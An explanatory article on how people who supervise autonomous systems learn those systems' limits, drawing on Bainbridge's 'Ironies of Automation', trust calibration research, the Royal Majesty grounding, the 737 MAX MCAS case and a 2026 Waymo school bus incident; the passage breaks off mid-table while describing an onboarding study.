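# Explaining the limits of autonomous systems to the people who supervise them

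## Supervising a system that usually works

An autonomous system is a machine or computer program that carries out a task without a person directing each step. Examples include driverless taxis, ship autopilots, computer-controlled chemical plants and software agents that write code. Nearly all of these still have a supervisor, a person responsible for watching, approving or correcting what the system does. Ships' crews and plant engineers more often call this person an "operator".

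A supervisor matters most when the system reaches a limit, meaning a condition, task or degree of difficulty beyond which nobody should rely on it. Manufacturers and employers explain limits through manuals, training courses, displays, alarms and written reports. Much of the research on whether these explanations help is older than the current generation of AI and comes from cockpits, control rooms and ships' bridges.

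### Who supervises what

Drivers are the most familiar supervisors of autonomous systems. SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into levels by what the driver still has to do. At Level 2, the car steers and sets its speed while the driver keeps watching the road. At Level 3, the car does all of the driving in certain conditions, and the driver is an unusual kind of supervisor who may look away but must be able to take over when the system issues a request. At Level 4, the driver has no part in the driving while the system is engaged.

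People in offices also supervise driverless cars. When a car stops behind a badly parked truck, a remote assistant can tell it that going around is safe. The assistant gives advice or information but does not steer, and may be responsible for several cars at once. The role is recent, and terms for remote support were among the additions reported in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021).

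On a ship's bridge or in a plant control room, the operator watches one large process for hours, usually with nothing to do. In *Meaningful human control in digitalization, automation/AI, and remote oversight*, Johnsen and Park (2025) drew on accident reports, interviews and workshops, and observed that people can need 10 minutes to notice a crisis, understand it and act correctly. Designers should treat that figure as a rough guide to what can happen, not as an average.

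Software developers who delegate work to AI agents are the newest supervisors of autonomous systems. The developer describes a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads files, changes code and runs tests on its own. The developer may approve individual steps, or may look only at the result and the agent's account of its work. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, describes this as the control-room job moved into white-collar work. Both jobs involve watching an automated system, but the comparison fits less well for the timing of errors, since a mistake in code can go unnoticed for months, whereas a ship off course eventually runs aground.

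### The conditions a system is built for

For road vehicles, the basic statement of a system's limits is its operational design domain, the conditions in which its makers designed it to work. These can include weather, place, time of day and, as BSI's *Operational design domain (ODD)* (2023) notes, the presence or absence of particular road features. An online glossary entry for *operational design domain* gives the example of a feature that drives only on well-kept, access-controlled freeways with good lane markings and no construction, in slow traffic and fair weather.

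A driver who switches this feature on in a sunny traffic jam is inside the domain. If the lane markings disappear at roadworks, the car has left the domain, though it may keep driving well for a while. The domain describes the conditions the designers intended the system to handle, and the system can fail inside it or succeed outside it. Success outside it is more treacherous, because drivers learn from it that the boundary means little. The wording can also leave a good deal to the driver's judgment, such as how much rain still counts as "fair weather".

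### What goes on in the supervisor's head

On June 10, 1995, the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, bound from Bermuda to Boston with 1,509 people on board, ran onto a shoal about 10 miles east of Nantucket Island. The officers on watch thought the ship was about 17 miles from there. Nobody was hurt, but the damage and lost revenue came to about $7 million. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (1997), a letter from the US accident investigation agency to the cruise industry, traces the grounding to the ship's GPS antenna cable, which came apart about 52 minutes after departure. The GPS receiver switched to dead reckoning, which estimates position from speed and heading alone, and the autopilot steered by those estimates for more than a day while wind and sea pushed the ship sideways.

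The crew had evidence that something was wrong. The second officer did not see a buoy where he expected one. Lookouts reported a flashing red light, and then blue and white water ahead. The officer acknowledged the reports but did nothing. When the master called the bridge to ask about the buoy, the officer said he had seen it. He later testified that he had checked the GPS and that the ship was on track.

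One of psychologists' terms for what failed here is situation awareness, which means perceiving what is going on, understanding it, and foreseeing what comes next. *Toward a Theory of Situation Awareness in Dynamic Systems* (Endsley, 1995) sets out the standard model, which treats attention and working memory as the main bottlenecks. On the *Royal Majesty*, perception worked tolerably well. The lookouts saw the water and told the officer, but he seems never to have put the missing buoy, the light and the water together and concluded that the ship was not where he thought it was.

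Automation bias is relying on a system's output, or on its lack of a warning, when other evidence shows that the system is wrong. The officer's answer about the buoy is a clear example. Users of AI show the same bias, and *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, from the Georgetown University research center CSET, describes resulting harms that range from false legal accusations to death.

*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. People rely on trust when fully understanding the machine is impractical, which is nearly always the case for most supervisors. Trust calibration is the match between how far a person relies on a system and how reliable it is in the case at hand. Lee and See use "overtrust" for trust that exceeds what the system can do and "distrust" for trust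 that falls short of it.

Resolution is how finely a person's trust tracks differences in a system's capability. Suppose an autopilot handles 99 of every 100 stretches of open motorway but only 60 of every 100 stretches of roadworks, and roadworks make up a tenth of the trip. It handles about 95% of stretches overall. A driver who feels 95% sure of it everywhere is right on average but far too confident in roadworks. Most explanations of limits are meant to improve resolution. An explanation succeeds here if it makes the driver warier in roadworks and no warier elsewhere.

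Lee and See also distinguish trust, an attitude, from reliance, a behavior. An operator may trust a system and still not use it, for instance because it takes too long to switch on. So even if an experiment finds that an explanation changes how much people say they trust a system, they may not step in at better moments.

The usual terms for how people misuse or neglect automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is overreliance, which leads to failures of monitoring and to biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of automation that would have helped, and false alarms are a common cause. If a fault arises in one hour out of a thousand, and the detector sounds falsely in one hour out of a hundred, operators hear about ten false alarms for every true one and learn to ignore the detector. Lee and See cite a case in which some paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers altogether.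 A remedy for misuse can therefore cause disuse, and anyone who measures only whether a warning makes people more cautious will miss this.

Parasuraman and Riley also use the term "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. The operator's job then becomes a by-product of the automation. The British psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge had already explained why such a job is so hard in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation".

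### Bainbridge's argument

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes a designer who regards the human operator as unreliable and therefore automates as many of the operator's tasks as possible. The operator keeps an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, including monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

Taking over requires skill, and skill fades without use. An experienced plant operator moves a process to a new level with few actions, while an inexperienced one overshoots and makes it oscillate around the target. After a long time spent only watching, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet a takeover usually comes when something is already wrong, so it requires more skill than ordinary running does. Knowledge of the process also fades, because people recall best what they use often, and they learn it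 properly only by acting and seeing what happens. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of the day relied on the skills of former manual operators, and that the next generation would not have those skills.

The operator also needs time to understand the current state of the process. Manual operators used to come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

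Bainbridge cited laboratory studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happened. Alarms can monitor the system instead, but then somebody has to notice when the alarms stop working. Having the operator keep a log doesn't solve this, since people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. And if a company installs a computer because it can make decisions faster and take more factors into account than a person can, the operator has no way to check those decisions as they happen. The operator can only judge whether they look acceptable, using the same judgment the company thought inadequate.

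Good automatic control compensates for disturbances, so it can hide a developing fault until the fault is beyond control. For this reason, Bainbridge argued in "Ironies of Automation" that "automatic systems should fail obviously" rather than degrade gracefully, a quality engineers often admire. The paper's last irony is therefore that the most successful systems, which rarely need human intervention, may need the greatest investment in training the people who supervise them.

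The paper is five pages of reasoning supported by a few studies, and it does not estimate the size of any of these effects. Later evidence mostly supports the direction of these effects. Endsley (2023), in *Ironies of artificial intelligence*, restates the problem as an "automation conundrum", in which more reliable and extensive automation makes its overseers less likely to notice critical information and take over when they must. Endsley cites a count of 26 automation-related accidents among major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. These accidents show that the problem is real, but we would also need to know how many accidents automation prevented to tell whether it made flying more dangerous.

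Automation can make a plant safer even if, as Bainbridge argues, it erodes the operators' skills. Suppose a plant under manual control has ten dangerous upsets a year and the operators catch nine, leaving one accident a year. If automation cuts the upsets to four, but the operators are so out of practice that they catch only half, accidents double to two a year. If it cuts the upsets to one, the same operators have an accident only every other year. Companies often lack the figures to tell which of these results they have.

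Supervisors can compensate by paying closer attention when they are out of touch only if they know when that is. Endsley reports a meta-analysis of 37 studies in which people's ratings of their own situation awareness had very little relation to objective measures of it. In a study of Tesla drivers, 46% believed that Autopilot improved their awareness, while 45% reported more complacency. Both may be true, since drivers relieved of steering can look around more but can also let their attention wander. Drivers whose attention has wandered are poorly placed to decide when to watch more closely, which is a reason to give supervisors information about the system's limits from an outside source.

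Machine learning makes it harder to tell supervisors what a system can and cannot do. A learned system's behavior does not follow from rules that someone can read, and Endsley notes that even its developers often do not know which features of a situation affect its behavior. An update can also change what the system does well, making a supervisor's previously accurate understanding wrong.

### Three states of a limit

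Supervisors can be told about a limit only once a person or an instrument has found it. The makers or owners may identify a limit before use and can then write it down or teach it. During use, the system may detect that it is in difficulty and can then signal this. Or it may not detect the problem and continue as usual without warning, in which case only evidence from outside the system can reveal the failure.

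The person supervising a system can have hardly any usable knowledge of a limit that its manufacturer knows well. On the *Royal Majesty*, the GPS receiver was designed to fall back to dead reckoning when it lost its satellite position, and the operation manual explained the symbol that marked the loss. The watch officers testified that they understood the symbols. But the NTSB found that none of them, except possibly the navigator, appeared fully proficient with the equipment, and it cited their lack of knowledge of this mode. The autopilot's manufacturer offered classroom and simulator training, but the shipowner had bought none.

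When the cable failed, the receiver detected the loss at once. It sounded an alarm for one second, showed small letters on its own screen and marked its position data as invalid. But the receiver was in the chart room behind the bridge console, and the installer had not connected the loud external alarm available for it. The autopilot was not programmed to check for the invalid marking. The central console kept showing positions as before, and the agency described the result as a "silent" failure.

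Whether supervisors know about a limit therefore depends partly on the system's design. The ship also carried a Loran-C receiver, which calculated its position from radio stations on land and was accurate in those waters. The agency concluded that the accident might not have happened if the autopilot had compared the two positions and sounded an alarm when they differed. It also recommended failure modes and effects analysis, a systematic study of how each part can fail and with what effects. This analysis reveals some silent failures before a ship sails, but it is not guaranteed to find them all, so the agency also wanted officers to keep looking out of the window.

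### Three purposes, on different clocks

People explain limits to prevent incidents, to maintain throughput (how much work a group of systems and its supervisors complete in a given time) and to support audits after failures. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as a combination of understanding, intervention and traceable responsibility. Prevention depends on understanding and intervention, while audits depend on traceable responsibility. They don't list throughput, but a company that pays for the supervisors has to consider it too.

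An operator may have only seconds to understand a failure, while an investigator has months. Bainbridge thought that the very fastest failures, such as some in a nuclear reactor, needed an automatic response, and that no explanation could arrive in time to help. The alarm on the *Royal Majesty* lasted one second. The NTSB's letter, dated 22 months after the grounding, covers the route of the antenna cable, the paint on it, the officers' training and the wiring of the alarm. The second officer only needed to know that the position on his console no longer came from satellites, and a screen showing the whole causal history would probably have made that fact hard to find.

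A message short enough to act on leaves out most of what an investigator will later want. Every pause to ask a person for help also delays the work, so a company has reason to make its systems ask less often, but any request it removes might have exposed a fault. Asking about everything is no safer if the supervisor stops reading the requests after repeated false alarms.

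## What a supervisor needs to know about a system's limits

When a message to a supervisor has to be short, someone has to choose what to include. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024), which describes remote assistance at Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, gives an everyday example. A car reaches a construction site with cones in an odd pattern and sends a remote assistant a question about which lane they close. The assistant may never have seen the street before.

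To answer well, the assistant needs to know which condition is causing the difficulty. If the message is only "unable to proceed", the assistant has to search the whole scene instead of looking straight at the cones.

Knowing what the car has and hasn't detected also helps a supervisor. Suppose the car has detected five of seven cones. A person looking at the camera picture sees seven and has no reason to suspect a problem unless the display marks the five that the car has found. A system can't list what it hasn't detected, so a written message will rarely help. Designers can instead show the camera picture next to the system's model of the scene so that the person can look for differences. Waymo gives its assistants live feeds from the car's outside cameras, a three-dimensional picture of what the car perceives, and a way to rewind.

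How carefully the assistant can check a request depends on what the car will do if nobody answers. After a power failure in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo told California's utilities regulator that its cars may request confirmation before crossing at darkened traffic lights, and that they wait until someone deals with the request. An assistant who knows this can take a second look. By contrast, the autopilot on the *Royal Majesty* kept steering by estimated positions as long as nobody intervened.

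The message should also make clear what the person is supposed to do. Waymo's assistants can report that a lane is closed, tell the car to use a particular lane, or propose a path for it to consider. People may check less carefully if they think they are only reporting a fact than if they know they are approving a maneuver.

The assistant needs to know how long they have to answer and how old the picture is, because the street keeps changing before they answer. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds to assistants in the United States and 250 milliseconds to those abroad. A person usually takes much longer than that to look at a scene and understand it, so the picture ages mostly while the assistant is thinking.

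Finally, the assistant needs to know how sure the system is. A quick check is enough for "left lane closed, 95%", but at 55% the assistant needs to look at the scene afresh. The number helps only if it is calibrated, meaning that the system is right in about 95% of the cases it marks 95%. Display experiments can test whether operators use such numbers well.

Few messages should contain all of this. Luckcuck, Taylor and Farrell (2022), in *An Abstract Architecture for Explainable Autonomy in Hazardous Environments*, suggest that a system should explain less in an emergency, because people need the time to avert the danger. They add that too much detail can delay an operator's decision even in normal operation. One way to shorten a message is to leave out whatever never changes. If a car always waits for an answer, the company can teach its assistants that once, and the message can describe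 only the cones.

### Performance, process and purpose

Lee and See say people base their trust in automation on three kinds of information: performance, process and purpose. Performance covers what the system does and has done, including how often it succeeds. Process covers how it works and whether its method suits the situation. Purpose covers why its designers built it and whether people are using it as the designers intended.

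The fact that the imaginary autopilot handles only 60 of every 100 stretches of roadworks is performance information. The driver might also learn that it steers by painted lane markings, which is process information, or that its makers designed it for freeways without construction, which is purpose information.

Any of these facts would make a driver warier at roadworks, but some are more useful than others in new conditions. If snow covers the road, the success rate at roadworks is no help, and the statement of purpose doesn't mention snow. A driver who knows that the autopilot relies on lane markings can work out that it probably won't work well. If it does drift out of its lane, that driver will understand why and can go on using it in clear weather, whereas a driver who knows only the success rate may stop using it altogether.

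Process information also has drawbacks. The driver has to infer the system's limits from it, perhaps at speed and with little warning. The makers of a learned system often can't give drivers a fact as simple as "it follows the paint", so performance information, broken down by condition, may be the best they can honestly offer.

The three categories are better suited to a manual or a training course than to an alarm, because they describe what a person learns about a system over weeks of use, and most of that doesn't change from hour to hour.

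### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Jessie Chen and colleagues published the US Army Research Laboratory's Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which sets out what robots and software agents should show the people working alongside them during operation. It has three levels, which support the three parts of Endsley's account of situation awareness: perceiving, understanding and foreseeing. Level 1 is the agent's current state, goals and plan. Level 2 is its reasoning, including the constraints that led it to this plan. Level 3 is its projection of what will happen next, with the uncertainty in that projection.

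A wheeled rover in Luckcuck and colleagues' paper patrols a store of low-level nuclear waste, taking radiation readings at fixed waypoints and keeping its distance from the steel drums. On the way from Waypoint A to Waypoint B, its software interprets sensor data as an obstacle, and the rover turns toward Waypoint C. At Level 1, the operator would see that the rover is heading for C and has detected an obstacle between A and B. At Level 2, the operator would learn that it turned away from B because its rules forbid collisions. At Level 3, the operator might also learn that the rover will reach C in four minutes, that there is a 70% chance that the obstacle is real, and that this patrol will produce no reading for B.

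An operator can often find a limit from Level 1 alone, even though Level 3 contains the uncertainty. Luckcuck and colleagues suggest that the rover could send a picture of the obstacle along with its explanation. If the picture shows a shadow on the floor, the operator learns that shadows confuse the rover, even if the software puts its confidence at 99%. This is important for silent failures, where the system's own statement of uncertainty is wrong.

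The SAT model and Lee and See's categories overlap less than they seem to. Both include something like a goal, but Lee and See mean the designers' reason for building the system, while Level 1 shows what the agent is trying to do now. Process information resembles Level 2, except that it describes the general method and Level 2 gives the reason for one choice. A track record is performance information, but it can also support a Level 3 forecast. If a rover judged 70 of its last 100 obstacles correctly, that record gives some justification for showing a 70% chance that it will judge the next one correctly.

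Neither framework separately covers what the person should do or by when. A rover could display all three levels perfectly and still leave its operator unsure whether anyone needed to act. This gap may be small for an operator who watches one robot continuously, but a remote assistant who first sees a street when a request arrives depends on that request for this information.

### Where the reasons come from

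Level 2 assumes that the displayed reason is the real one. *"Explanation" is Not a Technical Term* (Gilpin, Paley and colleagues, 2022) uses "faithfulness" for how well an explanation describes the underlying model. Many popular methods for explaining neural networks are only approximately faithful. One produces a saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that mattered most to the network's output. Such a map can still be useful. On a medical scan, it might highlight the hospital's name, revealing that the network bases its diagnosis on where the image came from. But these maps can also mislead, and a supervisor has no easy way to tell when they do.

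Luckcuck and colleagues propose dealing with this by controlling how the system makes decisions, using a "Central Executive" that receives all of the rover's information. Inside it, a program called a belief-desire-intention agent turns sensor data into logical statements about the world, known as beliefs, and uses them to choose among plans that people wrote in advance. A second component, the Explainer, stores the data, the beliefs and the event that triggered each plan. When the operator asks why the rover went to C instead of B, the Explainer looks up the stored chain of events, so the reason it gives is the one the agent acted on.

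The design uses neural networks only for narrower jobs, such as classifying objects in camera images. The Explainer can trace the turn back to the belief that there was an obstacle, but it can't use the rules and plans to explain why the network classified a shadow as an obstacle. A supervisor who wants to know the system's limits may need that second explanation more. The paper describes a design with worked examples, and the system had not yet been built.

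The Explainer would answer questions about actions the rover won't take, as well as questions about its past actions. For example, a nuclear inspector might ask why the rover can't go to Waypoint X. The Explainer makes the agent evaluate the instruction without carrying it out, finds that no plan can succeed, and reports that X is closer to a drum than the rules allow. An inspector could test a list of forbidden actions this way in simulation, before anyone attached the software to a robot.

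This dry run only finds limits that someone has written into the rules or the map. If the rover's sensors don't detect a patch of oil on the floor, the agent will evaluate a route across it and find nothing wrong. Supervisors could easily misread a successful dry run as proof that the rover can do a task, when it shows only that the rover's rules don't prevent the task.

### Different people, different explanations

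Gilpin and colleagues describe a self-driving car that hits a wall to avoid a pedestrian. A developer wants to know how the car interpreted its inputs, to improve the software. A passenger wants to know that the car hit the wall to save someone's life. A court wants the rule behind the decision, to determine who pays for the wall. Each explanation may be true but useless to the other two parties.

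*Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (Omeiza, Webb and colleagues, 2021) divides audiences into end users, technical staff, and regulators and insurers. Supervisors fit awkwardly into this scheme because the end users include passengers and pedestrians as well as an "auxiliary driver" who can take part in the driving. A reason for a sudden stop may satisfy a passenger, but the auxiliary driver needs to know whether to act. Reassurance that would be harmless to the passenger could delay the driver's response.

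Guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency distinguishes explanations partly by when people use them. "Operational" explainability is for people using an AI system at work. The other kind is for development and "post-ops", meaning analysis after the system has been in operation. The guidance covers operational explainability in its chapter on human factors and the other kind in its chapter on AI assurance, which deals with evidence that engineers built the system properly. If software recommends a diversion airport, the pilot needs the main reason, perhaps the runway's length, while there is still fuel to choose another airport. An analyst reviewing the recommendation a month later needs the inputs and the software version, but less urgently.

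In November 2025, EASA published Notice of Proposed Amendment 2025-07 for a three-month consultation. It proposes detailed specifications for AI trustworthiness in response to the EU's AI Act. AIN's *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (2025) reported that the agency intends the notice to prepare for AI that assists people or works in a team with them. The specifications are not yet binding.

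*In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) defines an explanation as a piece of information that helps a representative of a target group understand a matter, in a given context and with a given goal. By this definition, whether "GPS signal lost" is an explanation depends on who will read it and what they are supposed to achieve with it. The message may be enough for an officer who knows what the autopilot does without GPS, but it does little to help one who doesn't.

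Leue and colleagues also allow one system to explain another. Their example is a home app that reports on a coffee machine, but the idea has safety uses. For instance, a separate program could have run the position check that the *Royal Majesty*'s autopilot lacked.

For *Should AI Systems in Nuclear Facilities Explain Decisions the Way Humans Do?*, Taylor, Jay and colleagues (2022) interviewed 16 people with a stake in the nuclear industry. They presented scenarios, asked participants what information they would want, and compared the answers with how people explain things to each other. Sixteen interviews can turn up needs that engineers had not thought of, but they are too few to show how common each need is. Luckcuck and colleagues, who draw on this work, want designers to consult every group that will depend on the explanations, including regulators.

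What people ask for may also differ from what would help them. Luckcuck and colleagues cite two small studies, with 30 and 38 participants, in which people often preferred explanations that mention an action's goal. In the larger study, the researchers suspected that participants might just have liked the longer and more detailed explanations. Gilpin and colleagues cite a 1978 experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer, in which people let a stranger go ahead of them at a photocopier almost as often when the stranger said "because I have to make copies" as when the stranger gave a real reason. The empty reason stopped working when the favor was larger, so supervisors with more at stake may be harder to satisfy. Still, a good rating from users is weak evidence that they learned anything from an explanation.

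Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory (2024) describe a more demanding procedure for AI in nuclear plants. They show users with different jobs and levels of expertise the AI's output and measures of how the AI reached it, see how the users interpret this, and then change the display. This procedure can reveal misreadings that an interview about what users want would miss. To learn whether the explanation prevents errors, researchers would also have to include cases in which the AI is wrong and count how often users notice.

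### The school bus in Austin

At about 7:55 a.m. on January 12, 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin, Texas, to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms out. Texas law requires drivers in both directions to stop in this situation. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) uses video evidence to describe what happened next.

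An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three passenger cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo car sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" A fourth car passed in the lane next to the Waymo car. A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo car drove past the bus, whose stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, and none of them hit anyone.

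The car stopped, its software flagged uncertainty about the right thing, and a person received a question about it in time. The failure on the *Royal Majesty*, by contrast, was silent. The table shows what the wording of the prompt conveyed and what remains unknown about the rest.

| What the assistant might need | What the prompt conveyed | What the NTSB has not reported |
|---|---|---|
| Condition at issue | A possible school bus with active signals | Whether the doubt concerned the vehicle, its signals or both |
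| What the car perceived | Nothing specific | Whether the car had detected the lights or the stop arms, and whether the assistant could see this |
| What happens if nobody acts | Nothing | Whether the car would have kept waiting, and whether the assistant knew |
| What the person should do | Answer a factual question | Whether the assistant knew that "No" would lead the car to pass |
| Time available | Nothing | Whether the assistant had a time limit |
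| How sure the car was | Only that it had some doubt | The car's own estimate |
| Cost of each wrong answer | Nothing | Whether the screen or the training made this clear |

The assistant may have had much more information than the prompt provided. The NTSB has not described what was on the screen that morning, but Waymo's general description of its tools includes live cameras and the car's model of the scene. An assistant who has done the job for months may also know exactly what the car does after a "No".

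Even so, the wording has a weakness regardless of the screen, because it asks both whether the vehicle is a school bus and whether its signals are active. "No" could mean that the vehicle wasn't a school bus, or that it was one with its lights off. If the car's software had already classified the vehicle as a school bus with high confidence, separate answers would have shown whether the person disagreed about that or about the lights. Splitting the question would add a few seconds.

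The two possible mistakes also have very different costs. A wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting behind nothing, while a wrong "No" sends it past children who may be crossing the road. Let *p* be the probability that the signals are active. Passing is the better choice only if

*p* × (cost of passing an active bus) < (1 − *p*) × (cost of waiting for no reason).

Suppose passing an active bus is 1,000 times as bad as waiting for no reason. Then the car should go only if *p*, the probability that the bus is active, is below about 0.1%.

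A single answer from a person rarely gives that much certainty. Suppose that assistants wrongly answer "No" in 2 of every 100 cases where the signals are active, and rightly answer "No" in 98 of every 100 where they are not. If the car's software starts with *p* at 50%, a "No" lowers it to 2%, which is still 20 times too high. If *p* starts at 90%, it falls to about 16%. The car should go after one "No" only if *p* was already below about 5%. A second assistant's "No" would lower *p* to 0.04% in the 50% case, unless the same misleading camera angle had fooled both assistants.

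These figures are invented, and the true ones could be more or less favorable, but they show why the car's own estimate matters even after a person has answered. An assistant who sees "90% sure that signals are active" next to the question has a reason to look again before contradicting that estimate. The car's software could also use the number to reject the answer. *Advice, not control*, which Waymo published five weeks after the incident, describes its assistants' input as advice that the system can use or reject. The system didn't reject the advice in Austin, and *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, lists the reason among the questions still open.

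It is too early to blame the incident on human error. The NTSB released a preliminary account on March 3, 2026, had not revised it by September, and has not determined a probable cause. The assistant might have misread a clear picture, or the picture might have been poor, and the cars passing the bus might have suggested that its signals were off. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months and warned against guessing at the cause before then. The agency has also been investigating another Austin case, from March 25, according to Audacy's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*.

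Waymo's cars had passed school buses before. In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, Waymo traced the behavior to an August 2025 software release that changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then calculated that they might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove on to clear the road.

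The most useful information here would have been the reason for the car's action, which is Level 2 of the SAT model. "Proceeding so as not to block the school bus" would have alerted almost anyone who read it, however confident the car was. But Waymo's assistants answer requests and do not watch cars continuously, so a car that decided without requesting help would not have shown them its reasoning. Waymo's engineers found the cause in October, while analyzing a rise in the number of such incidents.

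Waymo finished installing a fix on November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the incident on East Oltorf Street. A year later, NHTSA opened a query covering 2,895 vehicles to examine whether the fix had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reported that most of the incidents under review happened after the fix. NHTSA has not yet determined whether those cars drove on based on their own calculations, as in the recall, or after a person gave them an answer, as in January.

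## Teaching people the limits before they start

A company can teach its supervisors in advance about the aspects of a system that don't change from day to day, and tell them the rest in messages during operation.

Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2018), in *Calibrating Trust through Knowledge*, use the term "static knowledge" for what a person learns, before using a system, about what it does and what its designers intended. They distinguish it from real-time knowledge, such as the system's current state and next move, and from the beliefs people pick up from advertising, news and friends. Drivers already have those beliefs when training starts, so if an advertisement has suggested that a car drives itself, a course on its limits has to correct that belief first.

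For car owners, the main source of static knowledge is the manual. Khastgir and colleagues treat it as well known that people don't read manuals, and add that dealers rarely explain a system's limits well. Professional operators usually have to take a course and pass a test, so the course's content matters more for them.

### A function missing from the manual

Boeing's 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which made the nose more likely to rise in some unusual maneuvers. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. MCAS relied on one sensor that measured the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor wrongly indicated a steep angle, MCAS pushed the nose down in normal flight, and it could do so again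 a few seconds after the pilots corrected it.

Boeing did not tell pilots about MCAS. In its 2020 final report on the 737 MAX, the US House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found that Boeing had asked the Federal Aviation Administration in March 2016 for permission to leave MCAS out of the flight crew manual, and that the agency had agreed. Boeing also had a commercial reason to keep training short, because it had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

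One argument for the omission was that pilots already had a procedure for a stabilizer that moves when it shouldn't, whatever the cause. A pilot who sees the trim wheel spinning needs to know which switches to use, and a page about the software responsible would be one more thing to remember.

The argument depends on pilots recognizing the problem quickly, and the NTSB's 2019 safety recommendations on the MAX explain why that assumption was weak. When Boeing tested pilots' responses in a simulator, it made the stabilizer move but did not simulate the sensor fault that would cause this. In the accidents, the faulty sensor also set off airspeed and altitude alerts and a stall warning that shook the control column. The crews had to recognize the stabilizer problem amid these other warnings. The House committee found that in 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator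 and judged the result catastrophic.

Lion Air Flight 610 crashed into the Java Sea on October 29, 2018, killing all 189 people on board. In its 2019 report, Indonesia's accident investigation agency, the KNKT, listed the lack of guidance on MCAS in manuals and training as one of the contributing factors. The day before the crash, a different crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric power to the stabilizer and landed safely. So pilots who had never heard of MCAS could still save the aircraft, but Boeing had no good reason to expect every crew to do so.

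After the accident, Boeing and the FAA told pilots to use the stabilizer procedure if a bad sensor caused the nose to drop. Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed four months later, on March 10, 2019, killing 157 people. According to Ethiopia's preliminary report, the crew switched off the power to the stabilizer but could not move it by hand. The flight recorder then shows the electric trim working again, followed by another automatic nose-down command. The written instructions pilots had received did not prevent the second accident. When the FAA let the aircraft return to service in November 2020, it required simulator training as well as new software that compares two sensors.

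### What teaching does to trust

Leaving out a limit is an obvious mistake, but including it may not give people the right amount of trust. Khastgir and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator at the University of Warwick with 56 people, of whom 48 finished. Participants sat in the passenger seat of a Land Rover while it appeared to drive itself around the campus, and held an emergency stop button. A full drive took about ten minutes and included five hazards, such as a pedestrian who suddenly changed direction and a traffic light in fog or rain. A weak version of the car could handle one of the hazards, and a strong version four.

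Twenty-one people rode twice in the weak version, and 12 rode twice in the strong version. Before the second ride, a researcher read them an illustrated script about the car's capabilities and limits. The researcher explained that the supplier had saved money by using a single low-quality camera, and that such cameras have trouble in fog, in rain and with pale objects against a bright sky. The researcher also warned that the software might fail to identify who has priority at a roundabout. The researchers gave reasons, which Lee and See would call process information, so that people could work out other situations in which the car might fail.

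Average trust rose from 32.4% to 65.4% in the weak car and from 54.2% to 70.5% in the strong car. A control group of 15 people rode in both versions without the script, and their trust barely changed between rides, so familiarity alone probably doesn't explain the rise. Khastgir and colleagues take the result as evidence that knowledge helps people calibrate their trust. But the participants ended up trusting a car that could handle one hazard in five almost as much as a car that could handle four, which looks more like miscalibration by Lee and See's definition.

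The wording of the question may account for some of this. The researchers told participants that "trust in the system" meant trust that it "does what it says on the box", so a car could earn a high rating by performing as poorly as described. A second rating, of how well people could work around the car's limits, rose from 49.2% to 64.9% for the weak car and from 53.7% to 59.7% for the strong one, but this change was not statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that people appreciate a candid description than that the description calibrates their trust.

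A more direct test of calibration compares what people think of a system with how it performed on the cases they saw. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison using an AI that judges whether a skin lesion is melanoma, a dangerous cancer. The participants were 418 members of the public in the UK, without medical training for the task. Each participant looked at 15 cases. For each case, they saw the image, the AI's melanoma score, a reliability score for how closely the image resembled the AI's training data, and a map of the areas that had influenced the AI. They then rated their trust in the prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

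The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five kinds of onboarding:

| Onboarding | What participants saw before the 15 cases |
|---|---|
| Low information | No example predictions |
| Positive examples | Two predictions in which the AI was confident |
| Negative examples | Two predictions in which the AI was unconfident |
| Full disclosure | One confident and one unconfident prediction |
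| Limitations | The same as full disclosure, plus a demonstration that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output |

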